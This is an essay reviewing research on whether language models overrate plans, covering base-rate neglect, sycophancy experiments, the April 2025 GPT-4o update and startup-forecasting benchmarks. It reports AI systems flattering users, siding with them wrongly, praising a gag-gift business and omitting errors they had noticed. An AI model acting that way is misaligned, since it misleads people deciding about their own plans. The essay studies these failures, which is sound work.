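Companies first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions. If post-training rewards pleasant answers, it might make a model's assessments of plans more optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama tested the effect of post-training by comparing 11 open models with their base versions, which have the same architecture and initial training.

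| Model family | Pairs | Skew of base models | Skew of assistants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −12.4 to +16.1 | −21.4 to +9.0 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | −33.7 to +1.9 | +7.3 to +21.9 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. If each direction were a coin toss, the chance would be 1 in 32 for five falls out of five and 1 in 16 for four rises out of four. But models in one family probably share much of their post-training, so the nine pairs are closer to two independent observations than to nine. Still, two families are enough to show that post-training doesn't always push Skew in the same direction.

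Cho and Koshiyama say that post-training lowered the bias score in all five Qwen pairs but brought only three closer to zero. Qwen3-4B went from almost perfect consistency (+0.4) to −15.5. The researchers suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that the families differ because Llama's developers rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's gave more weight to truthfulness.

Some of the changes may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the models learned to do the task at all. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, and the instructions here ran to about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and required a fixed answer format. Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%. The smallest Llama base model had a Skew of −33.7, which means that its two estimates averaged about 33%. It may have been producing low numbers largely regardless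 of the question.

These comparisons don't show that assistants are more or less hopeful about plans than base models, because a change in Skew isn't a change in optimism. They also don't show whether post-training affects the use of base rates.

### How far one sentence should move a forecast

In another experiment, Cho and Koshiyama added a single favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario. In one scenario, a startup's founder had either ten years of industry experience or no previous startup experience. In another, a startup had either kept several customers through multiple contracts or seen its expenses grow almost as fast as its revenue. A favourable sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The average gap between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

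Relevant details should move a forecast, even one that started from a base rate. A 20-point gap from one sentence could therefore come from either the inside view or the outside view. Whether the gap is too large depends on how much the sentence reveals about the outcome.

Suppose a model gives a startup a 50% chance of success, but 64% if the founder has ten years of experience. The odds rise from 1 to about 1.8, which by Bayes' rule implies that such founders are about 1.8 times as common among startups that succeed as among those that fail. If a lack of startup experience lowers the estimate from 50% to 42%, that implies founders without it are about 1.4 times as common among failures as among successes. Neither ratio is obviously too large, but checking them would require data on real startups, which an experiment with invented ones can't supply.

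The number of percentage points that evidence should add also depends on the starting probability. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 raises a 50% chance to 64%, but raises a 10% chance only to about 17%. A model that added 14 points in both cases would be neglecting the base rate, even though each answer might look sensible on its own. Cho and Koshiyama added their sentences to scenarios that gave no base rate, so their results don't show whether models make this mistake.

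A separate test showed a clearer error. It presented evidence in steps that increasingly favoured or increasingly counted against an outcome, so the probability should have moved steadily in one direction. For five models tested in English, between 28% and 33% of the comparisons went the wrong way. This is a mistake whatever the true probability is, though some of the reversals may reflect random variation between answers. If a model doesn't reliably raise its estimate when the evidence for success gets stronger, its forecasts may rank plans badly even if they are right on average.

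The same five models did much better on a simpler rule, that the chance of two things both happening can't be higher than the chance of either one. They broke it in at most 10% of cases. But a model that follows this rule can still commit the planning fallacy. In the earlier example of ten conditions that are each 95% likely to hold, a model could put the chance that all ten hold at 94% without breaking the rule, although the right answer is about 60%.

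### When the prompt contains a base rate

In 15 further questions, Cho and Koshiyama stated the probability or made it easy to calculate. In one scenario, a venture capital firm invests in 10% of applicants, and in another, a graduate programme admits 25%. Every model gave the right figure, and the average Skew was zero.

This shows that a model can use a base rate when the prompt contains one and the task is to report it. But a business plan probably won't mention the failure rate of similar businesses, so a model asked to evaluate the plan has to supply that rate itself.

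The 60 main scenarios couldn't test whether models supply the outside view unprompted, because the instructions discouraged it. Cho and Koshiyama told the models to base each estimate "solely on the information provided in the scenario" and not to introduce external assumptions. This gave the models a reason to leave out base rates, such as how often small shops make money online. When GPT-5.4 explained its 72% estimate for the exam, it took the inside view, as the instructions called for, citing the student's attendance and revision but not pass rates.

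The choice of scenarios limits the test further. The researchers wanted reasonable estimates to fall between 20% and 80%, and left out cases with a nearly certain answer. This makes sense for measuring consistency, but it excludes plans with very low success rates, where starting from the base rate would make the most difference.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that combined a base rate with details of the case. The researchers told models to imagine that a company had hired them to supervise an activity that typically succeeds 50% of the time. Some versions added that the model knew the activity well, would be deeply involved, could run it freely or was competing against others. The researchers then asked the model to estimate its own chance of success and counted any estimate above 50% as an illusion of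 control, an exaggerated belief in one's influence over events.

Nineteen of the 20 models tested had a positive average score. The mean was 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to an estimate of about 58% in the usual form of the metric. So the models' estimates were fairly close to the stated rate, but usually more optimistic. Some of this optimism may be justified, because a supervisor who knows the work well may have a better chance than average. But competition gives no such reason for optimism, and some versions added no detail.

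### A record of past overruns

Malberg and colleagues also designed a test for the planning fallacy. They asked a model to act as a manager and choose what percentage of time to allocate to a project, with options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A second version of the prompt added the percentage by which similar projects had run late. A manager who learns about these delays should normally allow more time, so the researchers counted an insufficient increase as a sign of the planning fallacy.

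The 20 models scored an average of −0.02 on the same scale from −1 to 1. Individual models ranged from −0.17 to 0.20, and a random-answer baseline scored −0.05. At first sight, the models as a group didn't commit the planning fallacy.

A score near zero, however, could mean either that the models showed the planning fallacy or that they avoided it. In most of the study's 30 bias tests, the score only compares the two answers. If it does so here, zero means that the models allocated about the same time with and without the record of delays, which the researchers describe as the planning fallacy. If the score instead allows for the size of the past delays, zero means that the models added roughly enough time. Averaging also lets increases in some projects cancel decreases in others.

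The coarse scale hides small corrections. Suppose a model allocates 40% of the available time to a project and is then told that similar projects took 10% longer than planned. The corrected figure is 44%, but the closest option is 40%, so a model that made the right correction would give the same answer as one that made no correction.

The test can also penalize a model that already takes the outside view. If its first estimate includes extra time because projects tend to run late, evidence that similar projects ran late gives it little reason to add more. The test would then score it the same as a model that ignores past projects. Real completion times would distinguish the two models, but the scenarios don't include any.

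The materials also had smaller problems. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, wrote the details that turned each template into a specific scenario. About 3% of the planning scenarios failed a check for the number they were supposed to include. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 and have long had successors. The useful part of the experiment is its design, which isolates the effect of past outcomes by giving them to a model in one version and withholding them in the other.

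### Textbook base-rate problems

Psychologists studied base-rate neglect with invented cases long before language models existed. In a 1973 problem, Kahneman and Tversky described Jack, a conservative, careful man who has no interest in politics and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. They told one group of participants that the description had been drawn at random from a set of 100, with 70 describing engineers and 30 describing lawyers. For another group, the proportions were reversed. Both groups estimated the probability that Jack was an engineer.

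Nobody knows how strongly a love of mathematical puzzles suggests that someone is an engineer, but the answers to the two versions must still be consistent. The odds that Jack is an engineer start at 70 to 30 in one version and 30 to 70 in the other. The first odds are about 5.4 times the second, and the description multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio. Someone who answers 90% in the first version, which is odds of 9 to 1, should therefore answer about 62% in the second, because 9 divided by 5.4 gives odds of about 1.7 to 1. People who neglect the base rate give nearly the same answer both times.

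Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave this problem to several models 100 times each. They classified all the answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as rational, but none of Claude 3 Opus's. About 10% of Claude's answers resembled the typical human mistake, and the rest fitted neither pattern. Newer and larger models generally did better on the study's ten problems about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, got only two right. Even the better models date from 2023 and 2024, so Claude's failure is weak evidence about current models.

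The correct answers to Jack's problem could come from either recall or reasoning. The prompt repeated Jack's hobbies, family and occupations from the original problem, which textbooks and lecture notes have explained for decades, so a model's training data may include the problem and its solution many times. The model could then answer correctly without being able to apply the reasoning to an unfamiliar case. Claude's answers show, though, that even a famous problem isn't easy for every model. A fairer test would change the story, the occupations and the proportions.

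Another experiment by Bini and colleagues avoids this problem because its data were new. They generated random series of numbers, showed models a chart of the first 40 values and asked them to forecast later ones. Each series had an average of zero, and each value equaled a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. If the fraction is 0.6 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 30 for the next value and about 4 for the value five steps ahead (50 multiplied by 0.6 five times). Kahneman and Tversky recommended the same kind of adjustment toward the average for forecasts of book sales.

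GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were largely right about the next value. Their forecasts for five steps ahead stayed too close to the latest value, as people's forecasts do. Three smaller models made this mistake even for the next value. Telling the three larger models what kind of process had produced the numbers made their forecasts for the next value more biased.

Reading numbers off a chart is very different from judging a written plan, and these models are now old. But plans usually concern outcomes months or years away, so the longer forecasts are more relevant. In those forecasts, even the models that did well on most of the textbook problems gave too much weight to the individual case relative to the average.

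## Experiments and incidents in which the plan belongs to the user

The shops and startups in the invented scenarios belonged to nobody, so no answer could please or disappoint the person asking. In practice, people often ask a model about their own plans and make it obvious which answer they hope for, as in "I'm about to quit my job to open this café, what do you think?" A model might answer too hopefully because it forecasts badly, following the user's story and neglecting how cafés usually do. Or it might be sycophantic and say what the user wants to hear.

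Giving a model base rates should help if it forecasts badly, but may do little if it is sycophantic, because it may already have the relevant figures and leave them out of its answer.

### How to tell flattery from poor judgment

The simplest test keeps the plan the same and changes whose it is. Suppose 20% of a large set of café plans succeeded. If a model's estimates of the chance of success average 20% when the plans belong to strangers and 45% when the user claims them, the model is flattering the user. If they average 45% in both cases, its forecasts are too optimistic whoever owns the plans. The gap between the two averages measures the effect of ownership, even for invented plans, but checking which average is right requires real outcomes.

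Another test uses a user who hopes for a bad verdict, such as an investor who wants a reason to turn a founder down. A sycophantic model would lower its estimate for the investor, while a model that is merely too optimistic would not.

Researchers can also test whether a model answers differently when the user can't see the reply. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sets out this test for four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. It takes multiple-choice questions that a model normally gets right, adds a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varies who makes the claim. If the model's errors are only flattery, it should return to the right answer when the reply is hidden. A model that follows false claims from any source is giving too much weight to whatever the prompt contains. With plans, such a model would be swayed by a confident pitch no matter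 who wrote it, which is a failure of the inside view rather than flattery.

*BASIL* (2025) points out that prompts meant to provoke sycophancy may also contain valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. If the café's founder mentions 200 advance orders, the model should raise its estimate. But the founder's excitement should hardly change the estimate, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1: founders whose cafés failed were presumably about as excited at the start as those whose cafés survived.

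### The same work with a different owner

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early version of the ownership test. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated the requests, each time adding that the user had written the text, had not written it, really liked it or really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original. For the same text, the assistants frequently gave more positive feedback when the user said they had written or liked it, and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it.

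The measure counts how often feedback became more positive, but not by how much. More positive comments on a poem are also very different from a higher estimate of a plan's chance of success. All five assistants are very old.

Syco-bench, a set of tests by Duffy, comes closer to plans. One test measures how much a model favours an idea because it is the user's rather than someone else's. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran it on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, before trying to train the sycophancy out of it. The model scored 0.53, where any score above zero means it favoured the user's idea. But in a test where the user disagreed with a friend, it scored −0.28, meaning it leaned towards the friend. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the correlations between Syco-bench's tests are below 0.3. A model that stays neutral in a quarrel may therefore still favour the user's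 business idea, and vice versa.

A design from *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) would suit comparisons of rival plans. The prompt contains both sides of a dispute, one labelled as the user's and the other as the opponent's, and the researchers then swap the labels. Suppose a model comparing two business plans picks plan A 70% of the time when it is labelled as the user's and 40% when it is labelled as the rival's. Labelling the plan as the user's then raises the rate by 30 percentage points. The average of the two rates is 55%, so the model slightly prefers plan A for its content.

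Some assistants can infer what the user hopes for from a user profile or earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. The messages contained doubtful claims about facts, moral questions, the users themselves or their work. The researchers counted inappropriate agreement, in which a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate by about 7 percentage points.

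Giving the models earlier conversations also raised the rate, even when those conversations were with a different user. Long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly. So the models were doing more than adapting to one person's views, and personal conversation may by itself make them less likely to object. A founder who has discussed a café with the same assistant for months may get a less critical assessment than a new user would.

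### Praise and framing

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how much models overpraise. They scored the praise in each response and subtracted the amount warranted, which depended on the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user. For example, a correct sum warrants praise if the user is five years old but not if the user is an engineer.

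| Model | Responses with excessive praise, all subjects | Responses with excessive praise, moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% |

On economics questions with a known answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised only 1.3% of the time. The experiment didn't include plans, but a plan is more like a moral argument than an exam question, because nobody knows the answer when the founder asks. The rates for plans may therefore be closer to those in the right-hand column. The measured rates depend on what counts as too much praise, and two experienced schoolteachers who had not worked on the project agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels.

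Praising a plan is different from forecasting its outcome. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that a model can disagree with a user and still overpraise them. A reply that calls a café plan thoughtful and then gives it a 15% chance of lasting five years may be both flattering and accurate.

Accepting the user's framing can do more damage. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes this kind of sycophancy as adopting the framing uncritically, which leaves the user's flawed assumptions in place. A founder who asks which of two streets would be better for a café is assuming that opening one is a good idea. A model that only compares the streets answers the question without telling the founder how often new cafés close.

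The best-known figures on how often models side with users concern personal conduct. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* summarises tests of 11 models that Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. The models affirmed users about 50% more often than people did, and took the user's side in 51% of cases where an online community had unanimously judged the user to be in the wrong.

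These figures mix the two causes. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) objects to such comparisons because models' moral judgments already differ from people's, so a model may side with a user because it judges the user's conduct acceptable. Asking the model about a stranger who did the same thing would help to separate flattery from a difference in judgment. The paper also criticises tests that look only for changes after a user pushes back against a model's first answer. When users share their own ideas, flattery may already have influenced that first answer, and these tests will miss it.

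### Flaws that nobody asks about

A model can also leave out bad news when pointing out a problem would displease nobody. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 1,200 maths problems. In one problem, 10% of a library's books are in German, and a few sentences later the figure is 20%. They gave each flawed problem to 15 models twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors, and counted how often the models pointed out the error.

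| Model | Reported the error unprompted | Reported the error when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Average of all 15 models | 26% | 66% |

The models could find many errors that they didn't mention unless asked. Some reasoning models identified the contradiction while working through the problem but left it out of the answer. On the easier problems, o3-mini's responses were almost four times as long when the premises were flawed, but across all problems it reported only 14.4% of the errors unprompted.

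Two of the four kinds of error resemble situations that arise with plans. In one, the model had to continue a half-finished solution that already contained a mistake, much as a founder might ask for help extending a sales projection that starts from the wrong figure. In the other, the user asked a new question on the same topic after a faulty calculation, much as a founder with an unrealistic budget might ask only about marketing.

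If models behave similarly with plans, many could say roughly how often such plans fail but won't until someone asks. The problem could be even worse for base rates, because a contradiction is visible in the prompt, while nothing in a business plan shows that the failure rate of similar businesses is missing. If models rarely gave base rates unasked, that would not be evidence of sycophancy, since they also overlook plain errors in maths problems that nobody hopes to see approved.

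The comparison is limited because the models date from 2025 or earlier, and because finding a contradiction is a different task from recalling a statistic. Li and colleagues tested the checking instruction only on flawed problems, so their experiment doesn't show how often the instruction leads models to report errors in sound ones. The equivalent risk with plans is that a model asked for a base rate will make one up.

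### Asking for a number and asking for an opinion

One experiment seems to show that it hardly matters whose plan it is. Cho and Koshiyama switched the subject of their scenarios from "a person" to "you" or to a close friend who asks for advice. Skew, their measure of the mismatch between a model's success and failure estimates, changed by less than 2 points in the two models they tested. They conclude that sycophancy doesn't explain the bias they found.

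But none of the three versions presents the plan as the user's. "You" refers to the model, and the friend is the model's friend. The standard instructions also told models that they were outside observers of other people's situations and that it didn't matter whether an outcome was good or bad, which is close to telling them not to flatter anyone.

Skew also wouldn't detect the most natural kind of flattery, which is raising the forecast to please the user. Suppose a model gives a plan a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure when it belongs to a stranger, but 70% and 30% when it belongs to the user. The forecast has risen by 20 points, but both pairs add up to 100%, so Skew is zero each time. The perspective test shows that these changes of wording don't make the estimates of success and failure less consistent with each other. To find out whether they make the model more optimistic,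 the researchers would have to compare its estimates across the versions.

Even a proper ownership test with probabilities might find less sycophancy than users encounter in conversation. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites Kim and Khashabi (2025), who found that models are significantly more sycophantic when a user's message is framed as conversational feedback than when it is framed as an evaluation task. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that models agree more with beliefs stated in the first person than with the same kind of beliefs stated in the third person. A request for the probability that somebody's shop makes a profit is an evaluation task in the third person, whereas a user who asks "What do you think of my idea?" is asking for conversational feedback in the first person.

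Asking for a number also leaves a model less room for tact. An estimate of "15%" can be badly wrong, but a model that gives its opinion can list a plan's real strengths and leave out the failure rate without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) opens with an example in which a user tells Gemini 3 Pro about an idea for a paper on sycophantic AI and belief formation, and the model calls it "a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". The praise may well be fair, but it would fit a paper with a 5% chance of being influential as easily as one with a 50% chance, so it can't serve as a forecast.

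### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of sycophancy in a widely used product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

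OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new post-training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably made the shift larger because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. None of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

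Short-term feedback is especially misleading for plans. Someone who wants to open a café rates a model's assessment of the plan when they read it, years before anyone knows whether the café survives. Training on these ratings can therefore reward the model for an encouraging answer, and can rarely penalize it if that answer turns out to be wrong.

OpenAI's accounts don't mention business ideas, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes a widely shared Reddit post about one. The user had proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

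One post that spread because it was funny isn't evidence of how often the model praised bad ideas, and nobody published the earlier version's answer to the same pitch for comparison. Still, the incident as a whole suggests flattery more than ignorance. The model became much more agreeable within days, and the update probably hadn't removed its information about failed novelty products.

### What the advice does to planners

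*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* argues that people who take an AI's flattering verdicts as evidence can end up with beliefs far from reality, even if they reason by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a founder starts with a 10% chance of success and believes that a model approves of 90% of good plans but only 30% of bad ones. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the founder's estimate to 25%. If the model approves three times and the founder treats the replies as independent, the ratio is 27 and the estimate reaches 75%. But if the model approves of 90% of both good and bad plans, the three replies provide no evidence and the chance is still 10%.

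Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) report a similar result in *Harvard Business Review*, from an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Participants forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, then either discussed it with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

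The change in optimism is better evidence than the change in accuracy. Everyone forecast the price of the same stock, so the experiment tested accuracy against only one outcome, however many people took part. If Nvidia's price had risen far enough, the more optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The managers were also not judging their own plans, so the result may reflect what ChatGPT wrote about Nvidia rather than a tendency to please them.

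A much larger experiment found a benefit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included stock-market forecasts, investment choices and support for public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their decision with no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

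The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Accuracy on tasks with a correct answer improved slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

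The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure is the gap between people who lean one way and people who lean the other. If a chatbot made everyone 10 points more optimistic about a share, that gap would stay the same. The gain in accuracy is harder to reconcile with the managers' results, but it is an average over many kinds of task. A chatbot may improve people's answers to a probability puzzle and still make their share price forecasts worse.

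Neither experiment involved people with much at stake in a plan of their own. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leanings minutes earlier, and it is probably easier to talk someone out of a leaning than out of a company they have spent two years building. There is little evidence from founders. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites one 2026 study in which entrepreneurs' existing beliefs about their ventures shaped how they used AI, and the AI's responses reinforced those beliefs. That fits the worry about flattery, but a reinforced belief may be correct. Only the ventures' later results could show whether the founders had become too confident.

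## Business plans scored against what happened

A founder who gets an encouraging answer from a model won't know whether it was right until the business succeeds or fails. Researchers can avoid that wait by using ventures whose results are already known or will be known within weeks. Most of their studies test whether models can tell better ventures from worse ones, which a model can do without knowing how often ventures succeed.

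Under Bayes' rule, changing the base rate of success multiplies the odds of two cafés by the same factor, so it changes their probabilities but not their order. Suppose the evidence about café A is six times as likely if the café will succeed as if it will fail, and the evidence about café B is twice as likely. If 10% of cafés succeed, A has a 40% chance and B has an 18% chance. If 50% succeed, the chances are 86% and 67%. A forecaster who thinks that half of all cafés succeed will therefore pick the same café as one who knows the true rate.

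Base rates can affect a ranking when the ventures belong to different reference classes. If dental practices survive far more often than cafés, an average dental practice may be a better bet than a good café. But the forecaster needs to know only how the two classes compare, so it could rank the ventures correctly while being far too optimistic about both classes.

### A tournament on Kickstarter

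The strongest evidence of ranking ability comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), which tested models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into about 500 words, leaving out the product's name, the funding goal and the amount raised so far. Nineteen models then compared every pair of projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons per model, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers posted the predictions publicly before they knew the results, so leakage can't explain the models' performance.

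For comparison, 346 managers each judged three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 projects. They worked on paper and on camera so that they couldn't use AI.

The best model's ranking, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The managers' combined ranking scored 0.19, and the investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Gemini put about 79% of pairs in the right order, against 67% for the best investor. (The paper also gives 60% for the best investor, but 67% fits a correlation of 0.45 better.) With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and that investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best.

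This is impressive, but the models never had to estimate any project's chance of success. They had to write an analysis of about 300 words and then pick a winner. The prompt listed six criteria, including market size and team credibility, and none concerned how similar campaigns had turned out. By the published figures, 11 of the 30 projects (37%) reached their funding goals. A model that would have given every project at least an 80% chance could have scored just as well as one whose estimates averaged 37%.

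Knowledge of reference classes may still have helped. Nine of the 13 physical products reached their goals, compared with only two of the other 17 projects, which were apps, websites or software. A forecaster who always bet on the physical product, and tossed a coin when both projects were of the same kind, would have got about 69% of pairs right, slightly better than the best investor and much better than the managers' 56%. The comparison is unfair to the investors and managers because it uses a rule chosen after seeing the results. But someone who already knew that physical products do better than apps on crowdfunding sites could have applied the rule in advance.

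Gemini must have used more than this rule. To reach 79% overall, it would have had to get about 57% of the same-kind pairs right even if it got every mixed pair right, and about 71% if it did only as well as the rule on mixed pairs. The paper doesn't report the two kinds of pair separately, so it isn't clear how much of the models' success came from comparing classes and how much from the details of each project.

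The managers also ranked the projects poorly overall but still found most of the big successes. The top five projects raised $1.17 million, 78% of which went to two of them, a control ring for heavy keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner. The managers' top five picks raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's picks raised 50% as much. This measure depends heavily on luck because so much of the money went to two projects, but an investor would care about it more than about ranking 20 failures correctly.

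### Founders and an inflated success rate

In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to predict which of 9,000 startup founders had succeeded. A founder counted as successful if their latest company had raised more than $500 million, or had been sold or listed on a stock exchange at a value above that. The unsuccessful founders had raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start, and within eight years their companies had not been sold or listed and had not raised substantial further funding.

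The models received the startup's industry and the founder's education, past jobs and earlier company sales, but no business plan, names or dates. One profile describes a history graduate who had run a software company for six to nine years and sold a company for between $15 million and $50 million.

About 1.9% of such founders succeed, but Chen and colleagues raised the rate in their sample to 9% to make the results more stable. The paper includes the prompt that tested whether models could identify the founders, but not the one that asked for predictions, so it is unclear whether that prompt included either rate.

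Chen and colleagues report each model's precision, the share of its predicted successes that succeeded, and its recall, the share of actual successes that it predicted. Multiplying the 9% success rate by recall and dividing by precision gives the share of founders that the model predicted would succeed. The last column below estimates what precision would be at the real success rate.

| Model | Founders predicted to succeed | Precision at a 9% success rate | Precision at a 1.9% success rate |
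|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 59.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 53.7% | 18.5% |
| o3 | 1.5% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0% | 37.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 29.1% | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26% | 16.9% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 12.6% | 2.7% |

Given the same profiles, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted success for about half of the founders and DeepSeek-V3 for one in 200. If all nine models had started from the same base rate and applied the same standard, they should have predicted much more similar success rates.

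A forecaster who says "success" only when it is more likely than not should rarely say it, because few founders have a better than even chance, so a low total doesn't mean that a model was too pessimistic. More than half of the founders picked by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded, which fits that standard, although each model picked only a few dozen people. The other seven models fell short of it. Only 12.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's picks succeeded, so it was far too optimistic if "success" meant "more likely than not", but its answers may have been reasonable if "success" meant "worth a closer look". A yes-or-no prediction depends on both the model's estimate and its threshold for saying yes, and only a stated probability would separate the two.

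The last column assumes that a model would pick the same share of successful founders, and the same share of unsuccessful ones, at either success rate. If 9% of 10,000 founders succeed, GPT-4o finds 146 of the 900 successes. It also wrongly picks 355 of the 9,100 who fail, so 146 of its 501 picks are right, or 29%. At the real rate of 1.9%, only 190 founders succeed, and it finds 31 of them. The other 9,810 fail, and the same error rate produces 383 wrong picks, so only 31 of its 414 picks are right, or 7.4%. An investor who expected 29% would be badly disappointed, even though GPT-4o is equally good at telling founders apart at both rates.

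Even so, 7.4% would be better than the success rates Chen and colleagues give for leading venture capital firms (5.6%) and the startup programme Y Combinator (3.2%). To compare these investors with the models at the 9% rate, Chen and colleagues multiply the investors' results by 9/1.9. That can't be right in general, since it would turn a 25% success rate into 118%. Converting the models' results to the real rate of 1.9% avoids the problem. But the comparison is still rough, because investors can only choose among startups that want their money, and compete with one another for the best.

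Leakage probably explains little of these results, though it would have explained more without the precautions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web access, identified 15% of a sample of successful founders from the final profiles, while DeepSeek-R1, offline, identified 1.3%. When o3 saw profiles with only the founder's name removed, it found 20.6% of the successes, compared with 7.0% when it saw the anonymised versions. Chen and colleagues suspect that this difference came more from o3 recognising founders than from the extra detail in the profiles.

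### Whether models expect too many successes

*SSFF* (Wang, Ihlamur and Alican, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found a general bias toward optimism in models of the GPT-4o generation. The models consistently predicted too many startup successes when they had little data, and did badly when failures greatly outnumbered successes. The researchers attributed this to the models relying too much on founders' claims, which would be a clear case of the inside view.

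The bias doesn't seem to appear in all models or with all kinds of evidence. In VCBench, GPT-4o predicted success for 5% of founders, while 9% succeeded. The founders' profiles contained career histories but no sales pitch, which may partly explain why the model didn't overpredict success. No study has tested the same models on the same startups with and without the founders' claims, so Wang and colleagues' explanation is plausible but unproven.

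Figures from Wang and colleagues show how easily a sample can produce a misleading base rate. GPT-4 sorted about 2,000 founders into five levels by their backgrounds. In the top level, 92% had succeeded, compared with 24% in the bottom level, and the researchers conclude that top-level founders are 3.79 times as likely to succeed. But they had drawn equal numbers of successes and failures for the sample. If the real success rate is 1.9%, as in VCBench, the same data imply rates of about 18% for the top level and 0.6% for the bottom. That is about a thirtyfold difference, although the estimate is rough because the top level contained only eight failures. Anyone who used 92% as the base rate for an experienced founder would be far too optimistic, even though the figure comes from real outcomes.

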